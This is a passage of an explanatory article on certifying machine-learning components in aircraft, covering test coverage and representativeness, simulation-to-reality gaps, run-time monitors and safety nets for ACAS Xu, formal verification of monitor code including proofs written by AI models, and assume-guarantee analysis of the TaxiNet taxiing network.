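|---|---|
| All five inputs | 55,296,000 |
| Intruder's vertical speed and previous advice ignored | 192,000 |
| Unreachable conflicts and diverging aircraft removed | 76,416 |
| Combinations that existing simulations had reached | 2,001 |

The third step uses physical limits to drop encounters that cannot reach the danger zone in time. With ten seconds left and a maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can close a gap of at most 533 feet. The danger zone is 100 feet, so the method drops every ten-second encounter with a gap above 633 feet. The simulations, which nobody had designed for coverage, had produced 1.97 million rows of data but covered only 2.62% of the remaining combinations. The method lists the missing combinations so that developers can simulate them.

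Stefani and colleagues say the reduction to 76,416 combinations keeps every safety-relevant one. That holds only within the scenarios they chose, in which the intruder flies level. Most of the reduction came from the second step, which leaves out encounters where both aircraft climb or descend. Removing diverging aircraft is also debatable, since bad advice could turn them back towards each other.

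A combination counts as covered after a single test. If the system fails in half of the situations that a combination includes, one test has an even chance of missing the problem. Stefani and colleagues accept that coverage is necessary but not sufficient. Zhao and colleagues argue that even 100% coverage gives no estimate of the remaining risk.

Ten parameters with ten bins each have 10¹⁰ combinations, too many to simulate. Testers can instead cover every pair of values. Ten parameters form 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, and a single test covers one combination from every pair, so a well-chosen set could need little more than 100 tests. Such a set includes a test with low sun and a wet runway, but it may not include one that also has worn markings.

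### Comparing proportions

A companion study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), examined representativeness by comparing simulated encounters with a target distribution for each input. Values for the altitude difference between the aircraft filled 89.65% of the bins, but their distribution was far from the target because most lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target was spread over 2,800 feet either way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was 1.04, above the study's failure threshold of 0.5.

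The result depended on the measure used. The chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, was useless with so many rows because it flagged even negligible differences. The altitude data rated "good" on Cramér's V, a version that corrects for sample size. The targets were also experts' assumptions, and Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters may cluster near small altitude differences, as their data did.

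None of these ratings is strict enough to ensure that a bound of 10⁻⁴ found in testing also holds in operation. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence (Pinsker's inequality). The study rates a divergence below 0.05 as "excellent", which allows a distance of up to 0.16. Its best match, for the time until the aircraft are closest, had a divergence of 0.0002, which allows a distance of up to 0.01.

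Checking one parameter at a time can also miss a gap. If 5% of test approaches have fog and 20% take place at night, both shares may match real operation even though no test covers fog at night.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a broader investigation from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Their two-year project, MLEAP, produced EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and tried a range of methods for assessing them. No method could isolate a single factor, and all needed expert interpretation.

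Dataset size was a poor guide to quality. One collection of farm images contained 69,714 labelled plants but covered only 4 of the 48 weed families listed in a survey of weeds spreading in Europe. The consortium noted that developers could still use it if they limited the product to those 4 families. A dataset of lightning damage on aircraft had 28 training images, 6 validation images and 3 test images. Even if a system makes no errors on three independent test images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is 63%.

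An algorithm searched air traffic control recordings for rare combinations of speaker attributes. It found that the recordings included too few women with certain accents. Counting women and accents separately could have hidden this gap.

The consortium also enlarged the aircraft-damage data by altering existing images. The images of lightning damage then covered much more of the range of possible images, but the change in the distribution of dent images may have made them less representative. Developers have to over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them, which conflicts with keeping the data representative. In testing, engineers can manage this conflict with importance sampling, which corrects for how often each condition actually occurs.

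But they must know that share. The executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP Final report* explains that an objective estimate of completeness or representativeness requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena in question. It calls for much more research and describes an absolute measure of how well data match reality as an open challenge.

### Validating a simulator against real trials

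Simulated tests add the possibility that the detector behaves differently on a simulated image and a real one. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose real failures, from false alarms, when it produces failures that don't occur in reality. The true failure probability is therefore

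simulated failure probability + false confidence − false alarms,

where the last two terms are the shares of approaches on which each occurs. Suppose the detector fails on one in 20,000 simulated approaches, but the simulator draws every runway with fresh paint. If worn paint causes a failure on another one in 5,000 real approaches, the true failure probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the simulated one. Running more simulations only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

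More realistic images don't necessarily solve this, because the detector may still fail on different approaches in simulation than in real operation. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving, and 76% of them tried to reduce it. Only 61 reported on more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes, so most can't show whether better images also made the safety results more accurate.

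Zhao and colleagues propose directly comparing failure rates on the road and in simulation. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if engineers can be 95% confident that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points. Their confidence is 83%, rising to 91% with 4,000 simulations. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes.

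The permitted difference in this example is 200 times the runway detector's limit. Tuning the simulator until it agrees with the same 500 road tests also has the same problem as reusing a test set. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the check may be useless for rare failures, because a small real sample will usually contain none. They conclude that engineers also need evidence about the simulator's physical models and how its developers built it.

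Pairing each real trial with a simulation of the same situation gives more information than the real trial alone. Suppose the error in a detected runway position has a standard deviation of 3 metres across real approaches, but the difference between each real error and its simulated counterpart has a standard deviation of only 0.5 metres. A hundred real approaches alone give the average error to within about 0.6 metres, but pairing them with simulations and running a very large number of further simulations narrows this to about 0.1 metres.

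Pairing doesn't bring the same saving for rare failures. To show that false confidence affects fewer than one in 10,000 approaches, engineers need 29,956 pairs in which it never occurs. Each pair includes a real approach, so they could test the detector directly with the same number of flights.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, note that matched pairs are often hard or impossible to obtain, and that methods assuming a maximum gap between simulation and reality are valid only if the true gap stays within that maximum. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead bounds the gap statistically across all states of a system. A tighter bound requires denser sampling of the states, which is easier for an aircraft's motion than for camera images.

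Chen and Weng's method checks whether the true failure probability could be m by betting against m with imaginary money, starting with one unit. Before each real trial, it uses simulators to help choose a stake λ. After the trial, it multiplies the money by 1 + λ(y − m), where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If m is the true value, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so engineers can rule out any m for which it does. The method doesn't require pairs or an assumed gap.

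The method uses simulators only to set the stakes of its bets, so a poor simulator makes the result less precise but not invalid. In experiments with synthetic data and robots, the interval around the estimate was about 52% narrower than with existing methods, and about 32% narrower when there were at most 30 real trials.

Even a perfect simulator would not reduce the number of real approaches needed for the runway detector. The stake can't go below −1/(1 − m), because a failure would then leave a debt. Each success therefore multiplies the money by at most 1/(1 − m), and ruling out m = 10⁻⁴ takes at least 29,956 successes in a row, the same number as the zero-failure formula gives. Engineers could use fewer real approaches only if they had other grounds for trusting the simulator.

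### Conditions that nobody listed

Critics can object that any list of conditions is incomplete. For example, it may omit sunlight reflected towards the approach path by a new solar farm. The ODD would then have no parameter for this glare, the coverage count no bin and the weighted sum no term. If unlisted conditions occur in one in 5,000 approaches and the detector fails on all of those approaches, they alone add 2 × 10⁻⁴ to its failure probability.

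Field data have an advantage over simulation because a random sample of real approaches contains unlisted conditions in their natural proportions, whether or not anyone recognises them. Records of those approaches can also be used to estimate the chance that the next one brings a new kind of condition. Under a rule developed by Good and Turing, this chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of approaches. If 12 kinds have appeared once in 30,000 approaches, the estimate is 4 × 10⁻⁴. But no sample includes conditions that arise later, such as a new type of runway lighting. Zhao and colleagues raise the same problem for new roads and roadworks, and recommend repeating the comparison between simulated and real results after release.

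Releasing the system in stages, with pilots or other equipment ready to respond if it misses a runway, also limits the harm from unlisted conditions. After 3,000 approaches without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10⁻³ per approach. At that rate, a next stage of 300 approaches would have 0.3 failures on average. But the bound doesn't apply at an airport with different surroundings, so each expansion needs the same protection until new data accumulate.

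Restricting use works well for known dangers. In the fog example, suppose the operator switches the detector off in fog but fails to notice 5% of foggy approaches. The failure probability over the remaining approaches is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, well within the limit. Developers can't write an operating rule for a condition that nobody has thought of, so they also add monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs in service.

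## Surrounding an unproved component with proved safeguards

Engineers can also accept that the runway detector will sometimes fail, and limit what a failure can do to the aircraft. In this approach, called run-time assurance, they place conventional equipment that is simple enough to verify between the network and the controls. The standards body ASTM International describes it in F3269, a standard practice for aircraft functions too complex for conventional verification, whether or not they use machine learning.

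The simplest safeguard is an output limit. If a landing system turns the network's output into a commanded descent rate of u metres per second, a limiter can pass on min(max(u, 0), 8) instead of u. A one-line proof shows that the command stays between 0 and 8 whatever number the network produces.

However, the proof has to cover the actual code. Computers use a special value, "not a number", for results such as 0/0, and any check of whether this value is above or below a number returns false. A limiter written as "if u is above 8, use 8; if u is below 0, use 0" therefore lets it through.

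An output limit also doesn't adjust to the aircraft's situation. Descending at 8 metres per second for five seconds is harmless from 500 metres but fatal from 30. The Simplex pattern, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, accounts for the situation. It combines an advanced controller that isn't fully verified, a simpler verified backup, and a switch that hands control to the backup when the advanced controller is about to cause harm. If the switch and the backup work, the system keeps its safety property whatever the advanced controller does.

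### One switching decision

Consider a landing system that must not descend below 60 metres until independent equipment has confirmed the runway. The network guides the descent, and the backup is a conventional controller that stops the descent and climbs away. Engineers have established four facts:

- The monitor checks the aircraft every half second.
- The limiter lets the descent rate grow by at most 2 metres per second each second.
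- After a switch, the descent continues at its current rate for one second, and then slows by 2 metres per second each second.
- The height sensor is accurate to within 2 metres.

From a descent rate of v, the backup therefore loses v metres during the delay and v²/4 metres while slowing down. At one check, the sensor reads 82 metres and the aircraft is descending at 6 metres per second. The monitor then works through these steps:

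1. **Assume the worst current height.** Allowing for sensor error, the aircraft may be at 80 metres.
2. **Predict the worst case at the next check.** In half a second the network could raise the descent rate to 7 metres per second. The aircraft would lose at most 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 metres and reach 76.5 metres.
3. **Calculate a recovery from there.** The backup would lose 7 + 49/4 = 19.25 metres and level off at 57.25 metres.
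4. **Compare with the limit.** Since 57.25 is below 60, waiting for the next check could be too late, so the monitor switches now.

If the monitor switches at this check, the aircraft descends another 6 + 36/4 = 15 metres and levels off at 65 metres or higher. A monitor that switched only when the aircraft reached 60 metres would let it sink to 45 metres.

The general argument is a proof by induction. Suppose the backup can recover the aircraft at one check. The monitor lets the network continue only if the backup could still recover the aircraft at the next check, whatever the network does in between. Otherwise, it switches to the backup while recovery is still possible. An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, and the proof holds without any information about the network.

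In a normal descent at 4 metres per second, however, the same calculation makes the monitor switch to the backup once the aircraft may be below about 74 metres. If the runway confirmation usually arrives at 70 metres, the system will abandon most good landings. A slower backup or a less accurate sensor would raise the switching height further.

The proof also depends on the four facts. If ice on the wings halves the rate at which the backup can slow the descent, an aircraft that switches at 80 metres loses 6 + 36/2 = 24 metres and sinks to 56 metres. Engineers therefore have to base these numbers on the worst conditions in the ODD, which makes the monitor switch to the backup earlier than ordinary conditions require.

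### Checking what the network reports

The height monitor can't distinguish a runway from a motorway, because a smooth descent towards either produces the same height readings. Engineers need a check on the network's output or on the image to catch the error of mistaking a motorway for a runway.

A safeguard could compare the reported runway position with an airport database and satellite navigation, and reject any report more than 50 metres from the charted runway. Like the height rule, this check is simple enough to prove correct. It misses an error above 50 metres only if the database or the navigation signal is wrong. But it makes the camera depend on satellite navigation, which is a drawback if the airline installed the camera for landings without a reliable signal.

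A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each image by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, studied such detectors for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. He notes that in simple methods the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images often overlap considerably.

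When the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, a threshold that catches more unfamiliar images also raises more false alarms. In a made-up example, both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for familiar images and 2 for unfamiliar ones. A threshold that raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar images catches only 37% of unfamiliar ones. Lowering the threshold to catch 99% of unfamiliar images raises false alarms on 63% of familiar ones.

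Even a 1% rate of false alarms per image is high. With a hundred images per approach and independent alarms, 63% of normal approaches would include at least one false alarm. Designers can require five alarms in a row before the system switches, but at ten images a second, that adds about half a second of delay, which they must allow for in the height calculation.

It is also hard to define what counts as unfamiliar. Valentin asks how a detector should treat a new combination of features that appeared separately in training, such as a wet runway at night when the training images showed wet runways by day and dry ones at night. If the network handles the combination well, an alarm is a nuisance. He proposes withholding some combinations from training and using them as tests.

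Another problem is feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same internal representation as a familiar one. A detector that works from this representation then can't distinguish the two images. Valentin proposes a model that detects unfamiliar inputs using several deliberately different networks, since they are less likely to agree on images unlike their training data.

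Unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error, since the detector may also miss a runway in an ordinary-looking image. When engineers fit the monitor to data too, they can't prove it correct either, so they have to measure how often it misses a failure.

### The cost of measuring a monitor

If the runway detector fails on one approach in 10,000 and its monitor misses 1% of those failures, the probability of an undetected failure is

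10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

The multiplication is valid only if the 1% is the miss rate among the network's actual failures. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, testers need 299 failures with none missed, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Since the network fails once in 10,000 approaches, collecting 299 failures takes about 3 million approaches.

Without a monitor, supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ would also take about 3 million approaches without a failure. So if testers have to wait for failures to occur naturally, a monitor makes the system safer but doesn't reduce the testing needed to demonstrate its safety. Confidence is also slightly lower with a monitor, because the claim depends on two separate bounds.

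A simulator can supply failures faster. The search by Moss and colleagues found 571 failures of a runway detector in 999 runs, more than the 299 needed. But the search selected those failures, so testers would have to weight each one, as in importance sampling. If a few common conditions carry most of the weight, the 571 failures provide far less evidence than 299 independent ones would. The monitor must also respond to simulated images as it would to real ones.

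Testers can avoid most of this work when the monitor is simple enough to prove correct. For the position check, they don't need a sample of network failures, because the proof covers every reported position. Engineers then only need to estimate how often the database or the navigation signal is wrong, which they can do from equipment already in service.

### Failures that the component and its monitor share

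A camera network and a camera-based monitor may fail in the same conditions. Suppose fog causes half of the detector's failures. The monitor misses 1% of failures in clear air but 50% of those in fog, because hazy images were common in its training data. Its overall miss rate is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.255,

and the probability of an undetected failure is 2.55 × 10⁻⁵, about 25 times the figure calculated above. Developers who tested the monitor only on failures in clear air would have measured 1% and arrived at 10⁻⁶.

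In the worst case, the monitor adds no protection. If it can't detect failures on 1% of approaches, and all of the network's failures occur on those approaches, the probability of an undetected failure is still 10⁻⁴. Measuring the monitor's reliability across all approaches can't rule this out.

Using a different kind of sensor removes some shared causes of failure. Fog doesn't affect satellite navigation, so the position check still works when fog obscures the camera's view. Other shared causes remain, such as a power failure, or a runway that was moved after the training images and the database were last updated. The designers' assumptions can also be a shared cause. If nobody thought of glare from a solar farm, it will be missing from both the network's training data and the tests of its monitor.

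### Safety nets

For a few components, engineers can find every error before the component enters service and store the correct answers alongside the network. Researchers developed this combination, which they call a safety net, for ACAS Xu, whose lookup tables take up gigabytes of memory.

The network alone can be a poor substitute for the tables. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks from the Reluplex study with the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the tables advise "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where they call for a manoeuvre. Each network is meant for one range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and Boniol and colleagues do not say whether they kept to that range, so the comparison may be too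 harsh. An average over all states would nonetheless hide errors in the states that matter most, because "clear of conflict" fills most of the table.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, set out to compress the tables without losing safety. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), they fixed the speeds of both aircraft and set the time until loss of vertical separation to zero, which left the distance and two angles as inputs. They then divided the space of these three inputs into 304,000 boxes, with edges at the values listed in the table.

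For each box, a proof tool tried to show that the network's advice would be consistent with the table everywhere inside the box. A fast bound-propagation tool ran first, and exact solvers handled the boxes it left undecided. Any box without a proof went into the safety net, together with the table's own entries. A proof tool that runs out of time therefore makes the safety net larger without making the system less safe. In flight, a check module first looks up the current situation in the safety net and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

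The networks in the two best designs agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. The stored corrections took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes, but the networks took up roughly 122 and 218 megabytes.

Christensen and colleagues reversed the balance, using small networks and as large a table of errors as those networks required. They worked on simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems, and both trained and ran the networks on every grid point of those systems' tables. Training on the test points would ruin an ordinary test, but here the aim is to memorise the data because there are no unseen cases to generalise to.

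| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors to store | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of error table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with the 4 GiB (4,096 MiB) that a pure table would need and with the 512 megabytes of a current flight management computer. Both systems answered in less than 50 microseconds on a desktop processor, and they have to give advice only about once a second.

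The comparison with 4 GiB overstates the method's memory savings, because that figure is for a much larger system than the two simplified ones. A plain list with one byte of advice for each grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than either safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage could cut the vertical system to about 20 MiB. They also caution that their sizes don't predict those of a certified product, whose horizontal tables would have about 1.2 billion points per partition instead of 53,792. At that scale a plain list would no longer fit in 512 megabytes, so compression would be useful.

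Compression doesn't require a network. Boniol and colleagues stored the advice from five tables of nearly 90 million states each as binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a series of yes-or-no tests on the input, with any repeated part stored only once. The diagrams reproduce the advice exactly and take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table. They keep only the final advice, not the scores behind it, so they can't handle encounters with several aircraft at once, where the system has to combine scores. Safety nets built from networks that learn only the final advice, as in the study by Christensen and colleagues, also lose the scores.

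The two safety-net studies also guarantee different things. Damour and colleagues proved agreement throughout continuous regions of a single slice of the system, whereas Christensen and colleagues covered only the grid points, but for every time step and previous advisory in their simplified systems. In flight, their system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings, which are 9° apart if evenly spaced, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5°. For an aircraft 50,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of about 3,900 feet. The original tables interpolate between grid points, so their advice there may differ from the safety net's.

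### What agreement with a table leaves open

A safety net needs a table that already gives the right answer for every case. ACAS Xu has one, and Pagetti (2022), presenting the DEEL working group's research, called it the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)". The runway detector has no such table. Storing the images it got wrong in testing would correct almost nothing, because a camera will practically never record exactly the same pixels again. To correct similar images too, developers would need a rule for which images are similar enough to share an answer, and writing that rule is as hard as specifying what a runway looks like.

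Even where a table exists, matching it doesn't prove that the table is safe. The designers of ACAS Xu computed their tables by minimising an expected cost under a model of how aircraft move, so an exact copy of the tables repeats any errors that the model introduced.

Boniol and colleagues used their diagrams to check the tables against the ten properties from the Reluplex study, and four of the properties each failed for at least one table. Two of the four were originally about scores, which the diagrams don't store, so the other two are the clearer cases. One requires a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, but the tables used after a weak or strong right advisory sometimes give different advice. The other forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, but the tables used after a weak turn advisory in either direction sometimes advise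 a strong turn.

The tables may still be safe despite these counterexamples. A weak turn may be enough for an aircraft that is already turning, and the Reluplex study had found a property that was too strict. Boniol and colleagues don't decide whether the tables or the properties written by experts are correct. A safety argument has to settle this, for instance with a proof about the whole encounter, including how the aircraft move after each piece of advice.

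### Proving the monitor's code

Monitors and switches are conventional programs with a few inputs and an exact specification, so proof works well on them. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool for monitors written in Copilot, a language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer uses Copilot to state the conditions the monitor should watch for, and a compiler translates them into a program in C, a common language for embedded software. CopilotVerifier then proves that this particular C program does what the Copilot version specifies.

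The introductory example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings and calls one function if the average is below 18 °C and another if it is above 21 °C. In Copilot, the readings form an endless sequence. The C program has only five memory cells and overwrites the oldest reading each time, so the two versions look quite different.

CopilotVerifier translates one time step of each version into logical formulas. A solver then proves that if the memory cells match the sequence before the step, they still match after it, and that both versions call the same functions with the same values. Since the cells match at the start, they match at every later step. This is called a bisimulation proof.

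The tool also checks for operations that the C language leaves undefined. For example, adding 42 to a signed 32-bit integer overflows if the integer is above 2,147,483,605, and the program could then do anything. While testing the tool, Scott and colleagues found several bugs in the Copilot compiler. In one, the function for finding a number's sign returned 1 for zero instead of 0. They finished the project in just under a year by building on existing proof tools, whereas earlier verified compilers had taken teams several years.

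Scott and colleagues point out that this is verification and not validation, since it doesn't show that the monitor enforces the property the engineers wanted. In the landing example, a tool like this could prove that the code computes v + v²/4 and calls the backup at the right moment, but not that the aircraft slows by 2 metres per second each second. The backup is also outside the proof, because the generated code only calls it.

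### Proofs written by AI models

Writing proofs about ordinary programs used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

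The properties came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test became a statement that the program exits normally on every input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where the tests call the libraries, for inputs under 64 MB. They apply to a model of a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug. The work took a few weeks, and Claude repaired some of the libraries before proving them.

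These proofs are too long for people to review. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* that they total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. But nobody has to read them, because a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs one of the best uses of language models, since if a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. An authority would then need to trust the checker, the statement of the property and the model of the computer, but not the AI.

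CopilotVerifier's proof covers the C program in an intermediate form, so the final translation into machine instructions needs separate evidence. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers. That proof covers the machine code itself, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. The project combined AI models with expert guidance.

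For a landing system, this means it takes less work to prove the limiter, the height monitor, the switch and the backup controller's software. The same methods can show that the program running the network on board never crashes or corrupts memory. Engineers have kept monitors very simple partly because verification took so much work. With easier proofs, they may design more detailed monitors, which could model the aircraft's motion more closely and abandon fewer good landings.

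But someone still has to state what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Anthropic's project could take its specifications from fuzz tests because one can recognise a crash without knowing the right output. A detector can report a motorway as a runway without crashing, though, and no proof checker can reject its answer until somebody has defined a runway in terms of pixels.

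## Combining proofs and measurements in one safety argument

Engineers can prove part of a landing system safe without defining a runway. They state an assumption about the detector, such as that the reported runway position is never more than 20 metres wrong during an approach, and prove that the rest of the system is safe whenever the assumption holds. The proof uses equations that describe the controller and the aircraft. Engineers have no such equations for the camera and the network, so they measure how often the assumption fails.

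In the simplest form of assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that the conventional part of a system is safe under an assumption A, show that the learned part satisfies A, and conclude that the whole system is safe. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) was an early proposal to use this method for systems with neural networks. Nobody can prove that a camera network satisfies A for every scene, so engineers have to use a measured probability instead.

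Let U mean that an approach is unsafe, and A that the assumption holds throughout it. Every unsafe approach either breaks the assumption or doesn't, so

P(U) = P(U and not A) + P(U and A) ≤ P(not A) + P(U and A).

Testing gives a bound on P(not A). The proof shows that P(U and A) is zero, but only within its mathematical model of the controller, the aircraft and the wind. In a real landing, P(U and A) can be as large as the chance that the aircraft does something the model rules out.

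### Counting frames and counting approaches

Suppose the detector breaks the 20-metre limit on at most 1 frame in 10,000, and an approach has 300 frames. The chance of at least one bad frame is at most the sum of the chances for each frame, which is 300 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.03. This bound of 3% per approach is 300 times the limit of 10⁻⁴ that Durand and colleagues set for runway detection.

As with missed images, the share of approaches that contain at least one bad frame depends on how those frames cluster. It is 2.96% if bad frames occur independently, but only 0.03% if they come in runs of a hundred.

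A stricter target per frame doesn't solve this. For the frame rates to sum to 10⁻⁴ per approach, the rate per frame must be below 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, and showing that takes about 9 million independent frames without a violation. The 29,956 approaches that the zero-failure formula already requires contain about that many frames, and real frames are not independent. Engineers should therefore state the assumption for a whole approach and count the approaches that break it.

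Engineers should also make the assumption as weak as the proof allows. A controller can often tolerate a brief error, so they might prove that the aircraft stays safe unless more than five frames in a row break the limit. An isolated bad frame then doesn't count as a failure, but a long run of bad frames in low sun still does.

The proof lets engineers use recordings of landings that pilots flew, without allowing the network to steer. If they later change the controller, they need a new proof but not new flights. The proof doesn't reduce the number of approaches needed, since 29,956 safe landings would support the same bound directly. The recordings must also include the positions that the network's own errors would steer the aircraft into, which pilots may rarely reach.

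### Camera-guided taxiing

The most detailed studies of this method concern TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, and a controller then steers left, right or straight on. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how likely the network's errors are to take the aircraft more than 8 metres from the line or turn it by more than 35 degrees:

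1. They divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three.
2. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it reported each range for each true range. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix.
3. They replaced the camera and the network with a random draw that makes the same errors at the same rates.
4. They gave this model, together with the controller and the aircraft's movements, to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM calculates the exact probability that the model reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

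For example, 7,035 images showed an aircraft heading straight along the taxiway. The network classified 67.5% of them as "straight", 30.4% as "left" and 2.1% as "right".

Păsăreanu and colleagues published the full model, so readers can multiply its probabilities by hand. An aircraft that starts on the line and heads straight has a 39% chance of receiving a wrong steering command at the first step, and about a 7.5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within five steps. The model is coarse, and one wrong turn moves the aircraft a whole range sideways, so these numbers do not predict how a real aircraft would behave.

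The study also tested a run-time guard, which rejects an image if the network's internal values match patterns that accompanied errors on other images. The guard accepted 82.1% of images, and accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%. In the published model, the guard halves the chance of an unsafe state within five steps, to about 3.6%.

After the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The model treats the rejections as independent, which makes the chance of ten in a row 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Real images taken moments apart share the same light, so the system would probably abort far more often. The steering errors have the same problem, because the model draws a new error independently at every step.

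Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much this matters. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and built a separate confusion matrix for each. The network judged the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of an unsafe state over two periods of 20 steps, for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading straight:

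| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of an unsafe state |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled row gives the result when lighting is drawn anew at every step, as it effectively was in the 2023 model. This result is ten times too high for a bright day and just over half the figure for darkness.

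Watson and colleagues also proved a rule for changing light. Suppose that every period, bright or dark, has an error probability of at most ε from any starting distribution that meets some condition, and leaves a surviving aircraft in a distribution that meets the same condition. Then the error probability over k periods, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1%, the error probability over ten periods is at most 9.6%. So engineers can bound the error probability of a long journey without predicting how the light will change, as long as they have separate test data for each light condition.

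### Deriving the assumption from the proof

Engineers can also work out which network outputs would keep the aircraft safe. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) removed the camera and TaxiNet from the model and allowed any sequence of estimates in their place. An algorithm then found all the sequences that never lead to an unsafe state. This set is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, because any network that keeps the system safe must satisfy it.

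The resulting assumption allows harmless errors. For example, when the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right, three different estimates are acceptable because the controller turns left for all of them. The assumption is also compact, with 7 states for a 99-state model of the controller and aircraft and 301 for a finer model with 92,709 states.

A monitor can check a version of this assumption that refers only to the network's estimates, and stop the aircraft when the estimates violate it. The model with the monitor is provably safe. But for both versions of the network in the study, the probability that the estimates violate the assumption approaches 1 as the journey gets longer. This replaces a safety problem with a reliability problem, because the aircraft will eventually stop on the taxiway.

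In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) used a numerical limit on the error instead of a list of acceptable estimates. Their simulated aircraft taxies at 5 metres per second on a runway whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline. They measured a network's errors on test images and chose limits that covered a given share of those errors. They then calculated whether any sequence of errors inside those limits could push the aircraft off the runway within 20 seconds.

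The aircraft stayed safe when the limits covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, the original controller failed the check, but some controllers with different settings passed, so engineers could use the calculation to choose a better controller.

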